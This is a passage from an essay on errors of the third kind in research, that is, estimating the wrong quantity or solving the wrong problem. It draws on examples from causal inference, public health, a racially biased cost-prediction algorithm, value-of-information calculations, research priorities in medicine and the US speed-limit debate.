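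Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, replied that a credible estimate for part of a population is better than one for the whole population that there is little reason to believe. He imagined officials in California deciding whether to cut class sizes by 10%. They have an experiment from Tennessee, a study from Israel and another from Connecticut. None of these shows what the cut would do in California, and Imbens conceded that a single estimate is unlikely to settle a policy. But each should change the officials' beliefs, by an amount that depends on how sound the study is and how closely its pupils and circumstances resemble California's. Whether a study is worth paying for depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the result instead of before.

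As Sarvet and colleagues describe it, Stijn Vansteelandt and Oliver Dukes defend substitution differently. Their "assumption-lean" approach pairs two quantities. If strong assumptions hold, the two are equal and a single calculation gives both. If only weaker assumptions hold, the calculation still gives one of them, so the researcher has estimated something meaningful either way. But the researcher does not find out which case applies. Sarvet and colleagues think this makes it easy to slip from one quantity to the other, and they prefer an approach in which each scientific question corresponds to exactly one quantity. On that view, one quantity cannot be an alternative to another, because changing the quantity changes the question.

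The dispute is about how much a decision-maker can learn about the quantity that matters from an estimate of a neighbouring one. Locher and colleagues give the gap between the LATE and the average effect for everyone as the share of non-compliers multiplied by the difference between the average effects on compliers and non-compliers. Researchers can estimate the share, but they cannot learn the difference from the lottery. Locher and colleagues argue that a careful researcher who estimates the LATE must expect the difference to be substantial, since otherwise the researcher could assume it away and claim the average for everyone. This goes too far, because the researcher may not know how large the difference is. But a reader who doesn't know either has no reason to treat the two quantities as equal.

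Imbens is right that the officials should not discard the Tennessee experiment. But his defence depends on their knowing whom each estimate describes, because otherwise they could not judge how far to discount it, and identity slippage removes that knowledge. The one-question, one-quantity rule would prevent this confusion, but decisions rarely depend on only one quantity. Even his imagined officials hope above all to improve pupils' job prospects and accept test scores as a stand-in. A sensible compromise is to report the neighbouring quantity under its own name, next to whatever the data can show about the wanted one, even if that is only a wide range.

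FDA recommends that a company running a drug trial start from the clinical question and not let the method of analysis determine the estimand, the quantity to be estimated. If the company cannot estimate that quantity reliably, it should consider another. If it uses a treatment-policy estimand instead for this reason, it should also report the more relevant estimand and discuss its limitations.

### Causes of cases and causes of rates

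Researchers in the disputes over the LATE know that they have changed the quantity, but those in public health may change it without noticing. In *The right answer for the wrong question*, Schwartz and Carpenter (1999) describe researchers who want to know why a condition is more common in one population or period than in another, but study why some individuals within a population have it and others don't. Schwartz and Carpenter call this a Type III error and illustrate it with homelessness, obesity and infant mortality.

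The two answers can differ greatly, as in this example about homelessness, which uses invented figures. Two cities each have 1,000 low-income households, and every affordable home houses one of them. In both cities, a household in which someone has an addiction is six times as likely to become homeless as one in which no one does.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable homes | 980 | 900 |
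| Households with an addiction | 200 | 100 |
| Homeless, with an addiction | 12 (6%) | 40 (40%) |
| Homeless, without an addiction | 8 (1%) | 60 (6.7%) |
| All homeless households | 20 | 100 |

A study of individual households in either city would correctly find that addiction multiplies the risk of homelessness by six. A mayor of City B would be wrong to explain the city's high rate this way, because City B has half as many households with an addiction as City A and five times as many homeless households. If a treatment programme cured every addiction in City B, it would change which households were homeless, but 100 still would be, because 1,000 households would still be competing for 900 homes.

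A study confined to City B could not have revealed the importance of the shortage, however many households it included, because every household there faces the same shortage. Schwartz and Carpenter call for more attention to such invariant causes, which are the same for everyone in the population under study. A researcher has to compare cities or periods to see their effect.

The pattern in American cities is similar. Works in Progress' *Why housing shortages cause homelessness* reports that unemployment and drug abuse raise an individual's risk of homelessness but are negatively correlated with homelessness rates across cities. Rates are highest in places like San Francisco and New York, where wages and housing costs are high. The invented example is more extreme, since real people can share homes or move away, and someone who recovers from an addiction may earn enough to pay for a home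 that would otherwise stand empty.

Studying individuals makes sense for a caseworker, who needs to know who is most at risk to decide which households to help first. The mayor needs to estimate something else, such as how much the city's rate of homelessness would change if the city had 50 more affordable homes. Writing down the quantity to be estimated would show whether to compare households or cities.

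### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Prediction does not require a theory of causes, but somebody still has to choose what to predict. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs, and use commercial algorithms to find those patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The algorithm was meant to identify patients with complex needs, but it predicted each patient's medical costs over the following year.

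The study used the risk scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, they averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

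The scores understated how sick Black patients were compared with White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to receive the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In the simulation, the Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

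They then trained new algorithms on two-thirds of the same hospital's data and tested them on the rest, changing only the quantity to be predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The cost algorithm was better at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the other algorithm. Anyone who judged the two by their accuracy on costs would have preferred the one that was worse at finding sick people. The Society of Actuaries had used that test to compare the ten most widely used algorithms.

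Costs were a defensible choice because one aim of the programmes is to save money, and the most expensive patients might gain the most from better care. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent medical crises, so the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays would have been a more suitable target.

Doctors did little to correct the mistake. The hospital sent them information about patients above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolling them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking the same number of patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

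Chronic conditions are also only a stand-in for what the hospital wanted to know, which was which patients the programme would help most. It assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. The estimand is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it. An extra appointment may not help a very sick patient, so even with a perfect forecast of illness, the hospital could send its nurses to the wrong people.

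## Checking that the answer could change a decision

Researchers can define their estimand exactly, estimate it well, and still produce a number that nobody uses. Another check is to ask, before the study starts, who will act on the result and how it could change what they do. If they would do the same thing whatever the result, the study can't help them decide.

### Starting from the decision

Market researchers have a procedure for this, which Alan Andreasen, a marketing professor, described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. He called it "backward" market research because it begins with what usually comes last. The manager and the researcher first agree on how the manager will use the findings, then draft the final report with empty tables and charts. The researcher works out which analyses would fill them and what data those analyses need, checks whether somebody has already collected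 the data, and only then designs a survey. *Beginning at the End* (2017), a worksheet for new businesses from CAH Startup Lab, starts with the question of what concrete decision the business will make when the research is over.

*Why Is the Backward Research Method So Effective?*, by the research consultancy The Decision Lab, describes a bank manager whose branch is attracting too few new customers. In the usual approach, she explains the problem to a researcher, who lists possible causes, such as poor service or disgruntled staff, and surveys customers and employees. The researcher reports that some customers are delighted, a few are unhappy and most are indifferent, which she mostly knew already.

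Working backward, the researcher starts by asking what she is willing to do. She would give current customers gifts for referring new ones. She would also offer a better interest rate on new accounts, but only if competitors were doing so. She won't advertise in local media or change her employees' pay or schedules. The researcher therefore drops the employee survey and asks her how many customers would have to be interested in a referral scheme before she would start one. Her answer might look like this, with invented figures:

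| Customers who would refer a friend in return for a gift | What the manager would do |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Drop the idea |
| 5% to 15% | Offer gifts for three months, then review |
| Over 15% | Offer gifts permanently |

If she writes "offer gifts permanently" in every row, she has already decided and can save the cost of the survey. The table also makes it harder for her to decide afterwards that 4% is encouraging.

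Epidemiologists also draft empty tables, which they call dummy tables or table shells. CDC's training workbook *Creating an Analysis Plan* (2013) calls for shells that are "ready for publication except for the data". One of its examples has a row for each level of education and columns for people who do and don't use tobacco. An analyst who drafts it will notice that the survey has to record education, and in which categories. But the shell has no column for what a health ministry would do about each pattern, so the analyst could fill it in perfectly without affecting any decision. The workbook advises analysts responding to a request to find out who needs the answers. That advice would be more useful if analysts also asked those people to fill in the missing column.

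Existing data can sometimes show whether a study's answer could change a decision. Weaver (2006) describes a national insurance company in the medical field that wanted to increase its sales. Its managers thought they needed a study to track customer satisfaction so they could fix any faults and attract new customers with a reputation for excellent service. A review of research the company already had showed that most of its "lost" customers were medical professionals who had left the business for a while, and most of its "new" customers were the same people coming back. The company also already had the largest market share. Even a perfect satisfaction score would probably have done little to increase sales.

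There is little evidence that working backward prevents errors of the third kind. A researcher writing for The Decision Lab has used the method dozens of times and reports that it worked every time and left the clients completely satisfied, but this is a testimonial from someone who does such research for a living. The method also takes ten hours or more of discussion at the start, compared with an hour or less for an ordinary project.

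A satisfied client may still have solved the wrong problem. The bank manager ruled out changing her employees' pay before anyone had looked into why new customers had stopped coming. If underpaid staff were driving them away, the manager won't find out, because the researcher dropped the employee survey. It would be safer for the researcher to ask the manager what finding, if any, would make her reconsider pay, and to keep a few questions that could produce it.

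### What a result is worth

Analysts can quantify this check by calculating the value of information, which is the expected gain from seeing a result before choosing. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised the calculation in the 1960s.

Suppose a regulator has to approve or withhold a treatment. Approving it gains 10 units of health if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not, while withholding it gains nothing. The regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Approving it at once is worth

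0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5,

so with no further information the regulator should approve.

The regulator could first order a test of safety that gives a warning for 80% of unsafe treatments (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity). After a warning, the chance that the treatment is unsafe rises from 5% to about 30%. Approval is worth less than nothing once that chance exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the regulator should withhold the treatment. If there is no warning, the regulator should approve it. There is an 85.5% chance that the treatment is safe and the test clears it, and a 1% chance that it is unsafe and the test misses it. Testing first is therefore worth

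0.855 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.55,

which is 3.05 more than approving at once.

The same sum works for any study that ends in a warning or no warning. Compared with approving at once, the regulator gains by stopping an unsafe treatment and loses by stopping a safe one. If a share s of unsafe treatments and a share f of safe ones produce a warning, the study adds

(0.05 × 100)s − (0.95 × 10)f = 5s − 9.5f.

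A study might measure a proxy for safety, such as a chemical change in cell cultures that occurs with 40% of unsafe treatments and 10% of safe ones. The regulator could treat this change as a warning. If acting on the warning would do more harm than good on average, the regulator would do better to ignore it, and the study adds nothing. The table compares four studies.

| Study | Warnings among unsafe treatments | Warnings among safe treatments | Value added |
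|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test of safety | 100% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Noisy test of safety | 80% | 10% | 3.05 |
| Perfect measurement of the proxy | 40% | 10% | 1.05 |
| Perfect measurement of something unrelated to safety | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The first row is the expected value of perfect information, which is the 5% chance that approval is a mistake multiplied by the loss of 100 if it is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains that this is the most a health system should pay for more evidence on a decision. The second row is an example of the expected benefit of collecting one particular set of data, which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (2021) calls the expected value of sample information.

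Tukey (1962) made the same comparison in *The Future of Data Analysis*, where he called an approximate answer to the right question, which is often vague, "far better" than an exact answer to the wrong one, which can always be made precise. Peng (2019), in *Tukey, Design Thinking, and Better Questions*, calls this probably the paper's most famous line. Tukey's claim holds in this example, because the noisy test of safety adds almost three times as much as the perfect measurement of the proxy. A larger trial could also bring the noisy test closer to 5, but further work on the cell cultures would not raise the 1.05.

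But Tukey's remark does not always hold. If the chemical change occurred with 90% of unsafe treatments and still only 10% of safe ones, measuring it would add 3.55, more than the noisy test. The original proxy would also beat a sufficiently bad test of safety. A test that gave warnings for half of the unsafe treatments and a fifth of the safe ones would add only 0.6. So an exact answer to a related question is sometimes more useful than an approximate answer to the right one, as Imbens argued, provided that somebody knows how closely the two questions are related.

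A measurement can be related to the right question and still be unable to change the decision. Suppose the chemical change occurred with 15% of unsafe treatments and 10% of safe ones. A large study would find a real, statistically significant association between the change and safety. But seeing the change would raise the chance that the treatment is unsafe only from 5% to about 7%, still below the 9% threshold, so the regulator would approve it whatever the measurement showed.

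The value also depends on who is deciding. A regulator who initially put the chance of danger at 1% would approve the treatment even after a warning from the noisy test, because the warning would raise that chance to only about 7.5%. The test is worthless to that regulator, although it is worth 3.05 to a colleague who started at 5%. This is a good reason to name the person who will act on a study rather than say that it will "inform policy".

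In practice, all these figures are guesses, but rough guesses are often enough to show that a study would add nothing. A more serious limit is that the calculation covers only the options somebody has listed. If a lower dose would be safe but nobody has thought of it, the regulator can work out the value of every test in the table and still miss the best choice. Likewise, the engineers in Ackoff's story could have calculated how much a better study of waiting times would help them choose among their three kinds of elevator improvement, and still not have thought of mirrors.

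### What patients asked for and what researchers studied

Medicine has the best evidence on how often research fails its intended users. Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*, looked for waste at four stages: the choice of question, the design of the study, its publication and the quality of the report. They concluded that more than 85% of the investment is lost. Their calculation leaves out the choice of question, so the figure is not evidence that most researchers ask the wrong questions.

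Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, explain how they reached the 85% estimate. Of 100 studies, researchers publish about 50 in full. About 25 of those have reports clear and complete enough to use, and about half of the 25 have no serious, avoidable design flaw. This leaves 12.5 sound studies and 87.5 wasted ones, which they rounded down to 85. The three 50% figures come mainly from research on clinical trials, and the calculation assumes that badly designed studies are as likely to be published as good ones. They left out waste in deciding what to study because it is harder to estimate.

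The figure partly covers the choice of question, because Chalmers and Glasziou count it as a design fault when researchers begin a study without looking at what earlier studies found. They cite a survey in which only 11 of 24 researchers who had reported trials knew about the relevant reviews when they designed them. Some of the others may have spent years on a question already answered, in which case the value of their information was close to zero before they started.

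Chalmers and Glasziou had much less evidence on whether researchers address the questions that patients and doctors need answered. They cite an analysis of 334 studies, only nine of which compared what researchers wanted to study with what patients or clinicians wanted studied. In the best-known comparison, on osteoarthritis of the knee, only 9% of patients wanted more research on drugs, but over 80% of the randomised trials evaluated drugs. Patients and clinicians were more interested in physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping. Researchers had also assumed that pain was the main concern of patients with rheumatoid arthritis, but for most patients it was fatigue.

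This mismatch helped inspire the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose questions about treatments. Each of its partnerships surveys people affected by a condition and removes any question that an up-to-date systematic review has already answered. A public vote reduces the rest to a shortlist of up to 30, and a workshop ranks the ten most important.

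*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the treatments named by the first 14 partnerships with those in random samples of trials recruiting in the UK and registered between 2003 and 2012. The table gives the corrected percentages that Crowe and colleagues published later that year.

| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
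|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, diet, social care and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The last column shows the largest gap but is the least useful for judging research questions. A company that tests its own drug has to make a decision about that drug, and the trial will probably affect that decision. The middle column matters more, because charities and public bodies fund research on behalf of patients, and drugs were about twice as common in their trials as in the partnerships' priorities.

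The method may explain part of even this gap. The partnerships covered conditions such as tinnitus, pressure ulcers and cleft lip, whereas Crowe and colleagues did not limit their sample of trials to those conditions, so drugs may be more relevant to the diseases in the trials. The "other" treatments in the bottom row also include questions that name no treatment, such as what could reduce weight gain in people with schizophrenia, and the answer to some of these might be a drug.

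A study of kidney disease avoids the first of these problems by staying within one condition. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* (2015) started from the top ten priorities of patients on or near dialysis and their caregivers, and found that only about 20% of clinical research addressed any of them. The result was similar for papers in leading journals, registered trials and projects backed by major national funders. The other 80% can still be useful, because a kidney specialist may well change a treatment after a trial that addressed none of the ten priorities. But four of the ten received almost no attention, which is hard to defend.

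There is some evidence that asking users leads to different research. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. The trials were mostly about drugs, and mostly about cancer and cardiovascular disease, when funders mainly chose among researchers' own proposals. They covered many more kinds of treatment and a wider range of health problems when the health service and government departments set the priorities and then invited proposals. The funders also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The asthma partnership is a clearer case, because it made breathing exercises a priority, which led to a randomised trial. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group for respiratory research, said the subject would never have been identified without the partnership.

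The Alliance has since grown. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports that more than 150 partnerships have published priorities, and it analyses 515 priorities from 51 of them to find shared themes. This helps funders who want to address several lists at once, but it compares the lists with each other and not with the research being done. In *Research waste is still a scandal* (2018), Glasziou and Chalmers saw some progress in reducing waste but much left to do.

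### Research whose uses nobody can list

Basic research seems bound to fail this check. In 1987, Japanese biologists noticed an odd repeated sequence in the DNA of a bacterium. Their discovery led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR about 25 years later, but they could not have written "edit human genes" if a funder had asked them to list the possible results and what somebody would do about each. A rule that every study must name its user in advance would have excluded their study and many others. Chalmers and Glasziou report that over two-thirds of British government and charitable spending on biomedical research went to basic research, and less than 10% to evaluating treatments.

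The objection is correct about the value-of-information calculation, which counts only the decisions that somebody has listed. A value of zero means only that the study would not affect those decisions, and the largest benefits of basic research often come from options that did not exist when the work began. The Decision Lab recommends working backward only for applied research, so a funder who used it to reject basic research would be misusing the method.

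But a basic researcher can usually name a smaller decision, which is what to study next. One result might lead a laboratory to pursue a mechanism and another to abandon it, and the researchers can write down both responses beforehand. If they would run the same next experiment whatever the result, they are like the bank manager who writes the same action in every row. They may still have a good reason to go ahead, such as building a data set for others to explore, but they should be able to say what that reason is.

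People also remember CRISPR because it succeeded, and they forget the odd sequences that led nowhere. Cases like it are a good reason to fund many basic studies in the hope that a few will prove useful, but a weak reason to fund any particular one. They are no defence of a study that is meant to inform a decision. If researchers ask for money to help a regulator decide on a treatment, they should be able to say which result would lead the regulator to withhold the treatment.

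## Collecting rival formulations of the problem

Drafting the final tables in advance or calculating what a study is worth cannot supply a formulation that nobody has thought of. The obvious remedy is to ask other people how they would state the problem, and systematic methods exist for doing this. But the researcher still has to decide which of the collected formulations are wrong. Writers on errors of the third kind disagree about how to do that because they disagree about what a problem is.

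### Are problems found or made?

Kimball assumed that a real problem lay behind the client's words and that a patient consultant could find it. His cases support this assumption. The neutron beam contained gamma rays regardless of what the geneticist believed about his correction, and the two correlations came from the same observations whether or not anyone mentioned it on the telephone. In his cases, no client and statistician still disagreed about the problem after talking it through.

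Ackoff, Mitroff and Dunn hold that people construct problems by selecting some parts of a situation and leaving out others. Dunn's example is whether a government should impose air quality standards on industry. One person thinks pollution comes from the pursuit of profit and is acceptable for the sake of a healthy economy. Another blames managers seeking promotion in large bureaucracies, and points out that pollution was just as severe in socialist countries, which had the bureaucracies but no private owners. A third blames consumers who want powerful cars and air travel. All three could accept the same air measurements, but each would send a researcher to study something different.

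Kilmann (1979), in *Problem Management*, defines a problem as a gap between what is and what could or should be. A museum may consider it normal to lose 15% of its staff each year but be alarmed by a loss of 40%, so whether a given rate is a problem depends on the museum's expectations. Managers tend to explain the gap according to their training. A human resources manager sees poor relationships within groups, a marketing manager sees weak advertising, and an industrial engineer sees an inefficient flow of materials. Kilmann notes that the standard for calling one of these definitions wrong may be money, but could also be morale, public image or ease of implementation.

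Dunn goes further and writes that problems do not exist apart from the people who sense and analyse them. Kilmann, who shares most of Dunn's outlook, adds a "Type 0 error", in which a problem exists but nobody senses it. His example is an organisation whose expectations are so low that everything seems fine while it slowly decays. Dunn's claim is hard to accept because it implies that this organisation has no problem until somebody notices the decay.

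The two sides are mostly describing different parts of a formulation. Whether a beam contains gamma rays is a matter of fact, but somebody has to choose what the answer is for. Kimball's clients had already chosen, so he could treat their problems as things to find. In the dispute over pollution, nobody has chosen for everyone, so anyone who calls a formulation wrong should say which goal it fails to serve and whose goal that is. The accusation then becomes largely factual again, because a correct answer either would or would not help reach that goal.

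### Methods at the wrong level

Dunn wanted a more concrete test, so he defined the error more narrowly, as a mismatch between the method and the level of the problem. A first-order problem has agreed goals and options, so an analyst can solve it with a technique such as linear programming. A second-order problem is the whole collection of formulations that different people hold, and the analyst has to sort out the collection before solving any one of them. Dunn took the distinction from the rule in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* that whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection.

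Kimball's cases don't fit this definition, because the methods his statisticians chose and the ones their clients needed were all first-order techniques. A defender of Dunn could reply that each problem had no settled structure until the client explained it, and that any calculation before then was premature. But then every misunderstanding would count as a mismatch of levels, and the definition wouldn't exclude any of them.

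The definition is also too broad. In Dunn's scheme, a mismatch in either direction counts as an error of the third kind. A statistician who held a brainstorming session about the two correlations would commit the error even if the session revealed that both came from the same observations. Dunn's distinction is more useful as a warning than as a definition. Analysts whose method requires an agreed goal should check that people have agreed on one.

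### Asking until nothing new comes up

Whoever sets out to collect formulations needs to know when to stop. Dunn's answer is a procedure called boundary estimation:

1. The analyst starts with a few people who have a stake in the matter. Each names two others, the one who agrees with them most and the one who agrees least. The analyst follows up the names until no new ones appear.
2. The analyst gets each person's formulations from an interview or from documents. These can be objectives, assumptions, policies or suspected causes.
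3. The analyst plots a curve, with the number of people consulted on the horizontal axis and the running total of different formulations on the vertical axis.
4. When the curve becomes flat, the analyst stops. Dunn expects this to happen within 15 to 25 people.

Asking each person to name an opponent is the best feature of the procedure. Ordinary referrals lead from friend to friend, so the curve may flatten after a dozen people only because they all learned about the problem from each other. Even with opponents included, the method reaches only people whom somebody thinks to name, and it might have missed the junior employee who suggested the mirrors in Ackoff's fable.

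The shape of the curve also depends on the order in which the analyst adds people, so a second check on the stopping point is useful. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good worked out a rule for estimating how much a sample has missed. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have come up only once. If 30 of 200 collected statements came from only one person each, about 15% of further statements would be new, and it makes sense to carry on. With only four such statements, the figure would be 2%.

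### Thirty-eight officials and a speed limit

Dunn tried boundary estimation on a long American argument about speed limits. Congress imposed a national limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save oil. Road deaths fell sharply that year, but so did miles driven, as Farmer (2019) notes in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*. From 1987 states could raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates. Pennsylvania and New Jersey were sure the lower limit had saved lives, while Illinois, Washington and Idaho were equally sure it had not.

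Dunn analysed documents by 38 state officials responsible for reporting on the effects of the 55 mph speed limit. The documents contained 718 hypotheses for or against the claim that the limit saved lives, of which 109 were distinct. The cumulative number of distinct hypotheses levelled off after the 22nd official. The remaining 16 officials added almost nothing new, although they supplied about 300 hypotheses if each put forward an average number.

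The list included unemployment, the price of oil and industrial production, all of which affect how much people drive and how they drive. A researcher who only compared deaths before and after the limit could have credited it with lives that an economic slump had saved.

But the flat curve shows only that Dunn had exhausted what state officials wrote in their reports. Truck drivers or emergency surgeons might have added other explanations. More importantly, all 718 hypotheses were about whether the limit saved lives, so they were closer to rival answers to one formulation than to rival formulations. If asked what the limit was for, the officials might have mentioned oil imports, the reason Congress adopted it.

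Dunn also argues that a rarely mentioned hypothesis has more probative value than a common one because it challenges accepted knowledge. An analyst does learn more from a surprising idea if it turns out to be true, but its rarity is not evidence that it is true. In this case, the common idea that speed kills deserved more weight than Dunn gave it.

### Did the limit save lives?

Dunn put the causes he had identified into a regression model, which explained over 80% of the variance in road deaths. The speed limit explained about 15%, and he concluded that it was "relatively ineffective in saving lives".

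This conclusion does not follow, because the share of variance that a limit explains depends on how often the limit changed as well as how many lives it saved. Suppose a limit saves 3,000 lives each year it is in force, and all other causes give annual deaths a standard deviation of 3,570. If the limit's timing is unrelated to those causes, the shares are as follows.

| Years with the limit in force | Lives saved in each of those years | Variance explained by the limit |
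|---|---|---|
| Half | 3,000 | 15% |
| One in ten | 3,000 | 6% |
| All | 3,000 | 0% |

The figure of 3,000 is realistic. According to Farmer, a National Research Council committee estimated in 1984 that the national limit had saved between 2,000 and 4,000 lives in the previous year. Dunn needed to estimate the number of lives saved, but he estimated a share of variance and then drew a conclusion about lives, which is identity slippage.

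Later studies also contradict him. Congress repealed the national limit at the end of 1995, and many states then raised theirs. In *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009) attributed 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the higher limits (95% confidence interval 8,739 to 16,352). They estimated that the increases raised deaths by 3.2% on all roads and 9.1% on rural interstates.

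Farmer, who works for a safety institute funded by insurers, covered the years from 1993 to 2017 and allowed for unemployment, one of the rival causes on Dunn's list. Death rates fell when unemployment rose, but each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was still associated with an 8.5% higher death rate on interstates and freeways and a 2.8% higher rate on other roads. Farmer estimated a total of 36,760 extra deaths, or 3.8% of all road deaths in the period. Of these, 13,638 were on interstates and freeways. The rest, almost two-thirds, were on other roads, where the link is less direct because many have limits below the state's maximum.

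*What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) compares roads within California, Oregon and Washington. Some freeways got higher limits in 1987 or 1996 while similar ones nearby did not. Economic changes are less of a concern in this comparison because a recession would affect both groups. Where the limit rose by 10 mph, drivers went only 3 to 4 mph faster, but there were 34% to 60% more fatal accidents.

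Not every study found harm. Farmer cites Chang and colleagues, who found that the extra deaths after the 1987 increases disappeared within about a year, and Lave and Elias, who found that the risk of death on all roads combined fell by 3% to 5%. A more recent study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, described in Colorado Department of Transportation's *First do no harm*, linked higher limits to more crashes on two of the three interstates it examined. On balance, though, the evidence is strong that lower limits on fast roads save lives.

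Dunn could still say that the limit was ineffective compared with other measures, but that would be a different formulation of the problem. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*, a response to Friedman and colleagues, accepts that a 55 mph limit would reduce casualties. But it notes that 77% of road deaths in 2008 occurred at speeds of 55 mph or below, and asks whether lower limits on interstates are the best way to prevent deaths. A legislator with a fixed road-safety budget needs an answer to that question, and a correct estimate of the lives saved by the old limit is only part of the answer.

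Van Benthem shows that the answer can depend heavily on whose interests a formulation includes. A driver who goes faster saves time but uses more fuel and runs a higher risk of injury. If only these private effects count, faster driving is worthwhile for anyone who values a life at $6.0 million or less, as many people's choices about risk imply that they do. But faster driving also injures other people and pollutes the air. With those effects included, higher speed limits would be justified only if a life were worth at most $0.9 million to $2.0 million, well below the usual estimates. Van Benthem concludes that the costs to society were two to seven times the benefits. A driver and a regulator can therefore disagree about faster driving and both be right, because they are counting the effects on different sets of people.

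### Working with several formulations

A list of formulations doesn't tell a group what to do with them. Researchers in management science, mainly in Britain, have developed what they call problem-structuring methods to help people with different views agree on what to work on. One of the best known is soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and his colleagues at Lancaster University began to develop in the late 1960s. A team that applied its classic seven steps to speed limits might proceed like this:

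1. The team explores the situation without naming a problem. It talks to police, truckers, highway engineers and people who live near freeways.
2. It draws a "rich picture", a sketch of what these people do, what worries them and where they conflict.
3. It writes several "root definitions", each a short description of a purposeful activity. One might be "a federal system to cut oil imports by slowing drivers down", and another "a state system to reduce deaths by limiting speed". The full versions make clear who gains or loses, who does the work, what the activity changes, which view of the world makes the change worthwhile, who could stop it and what it takes as given.
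4. For each definition, the team draws a model of the activities it would require. Under the first, somebody has to measure the fuel saved. Under the second, somebody has to compare deaths on roads with different limits.
5. It compares the models with what people actually do. It might discover that officials report deaths every year but have stopped measuring fuel.
6. The people concerned discuss which changes would be both desirable and acceptable to them.
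7. They make the changes, and start again if the situation is still unsatisfactory.

The third step does the most to prevent an error of the third kind, because the team must write down more than one purpose before modeling any of them.

Cognitive mapping, which the management scientist Colin Eden adapted from George Kelly's psychology, begins with separate interviews. The interviewer writes each idea as a short phrase in the speaker's own words, if possible with its opposite, such as "police patrol back roads rather than interstates", and draws an arrow from it to whatever the speaker thinks it leads to. Asking why an idea matters leads up the map to goals, and asking how it might come about leads down to causes and options. A facilitator then merges the maps by joining ideas that mean the same thing, and the group uses the merged map to decide which goals and options to pursue.

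The disagreement over the 1987 speed limit increases shows how a merged map can help. Most researchers reasoned that a higher limit leads to faster driving, worse crashes and more deaths. Lave and Elias reasoned that it reduces deaths by freeing the police to leave the interstates and patrol more dangerous roads. On a merged map, both chains would start at "raise the limit" and end at the number of deaths, with opposite effects. A study of interstates alone could not settle the matter because it would miss the second chain. A study of all roads together could miss the first, since rural interstates account for so few deaths that an increase there might not show in the total, as two critics of Lave and Elias replied. Anyone drawing the map would have seen a reason to measure police patrols and deaths on each type of road.

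Neither method guarantees that the right people take part. Midgley, in *The Systemic Intervention Approach*, reports the criticism that hierarchy and coercion can prevent the open discussion these methods depend on. Boundary critique addresses this by asking what an analysis includes or excludes and who has the authority to decide. Werner Ulrich designed the first version for ordinary citizens as well as planners, with questions about who benefits, who controls the resources, whose expertise counts and who speaks for those who are affected but not involved. He asked each question about both how things are and how they ought to be. Ulrich argued that if planners refuse to listen, citizens are entitled to embarrass them into listening. Midgley adds that people others look down on may need a separate, confidential place to talk.

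Ulrich and his critics disagreed about when to use the technique. Robert Flood and Michael Jackson classed it as one method among several, suited to fairly simple cases of coercion. Ulrich replied that analysts should examine boundaries in every case, because they cannot know in advance whether a situation hides a conflict. He was right that every case needs an initial check, which need not take long. But Midgley points out that examining boundaries does not tell anyone what to do next, and that a group could alternate forever between redrawing them and trying out methods. In practice, people have to act, so they settle for boundaries that are good enough. This stopping rule is less clear-cut than stopping where Dunn's curve flattens, but it does not depend on having asked the right people.

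### Untested methods

There is little evidence that any of these methods prevents errors of the third kind. Practitioners have mostly published accounts of their own projects, and Midgley too illustrates his approach with interventions he took part in. Such accounts can show that a method is workable, but not what the same group would have decided without it.

In *The Fact-Net Model*, Ramakrishna and Brightman (1986) blamed errors of the third kind on management scientists' lack of formal training in identifying problems. They devised a diagnostic procedure and compared it with two existing methods by applying all three to the same unstructured problem from a real operation. Holding the problem constant was a good idea, but a single problem cannot show which method succeeds more often, and the inventors of one method are not the best people to judge it against its rivals.

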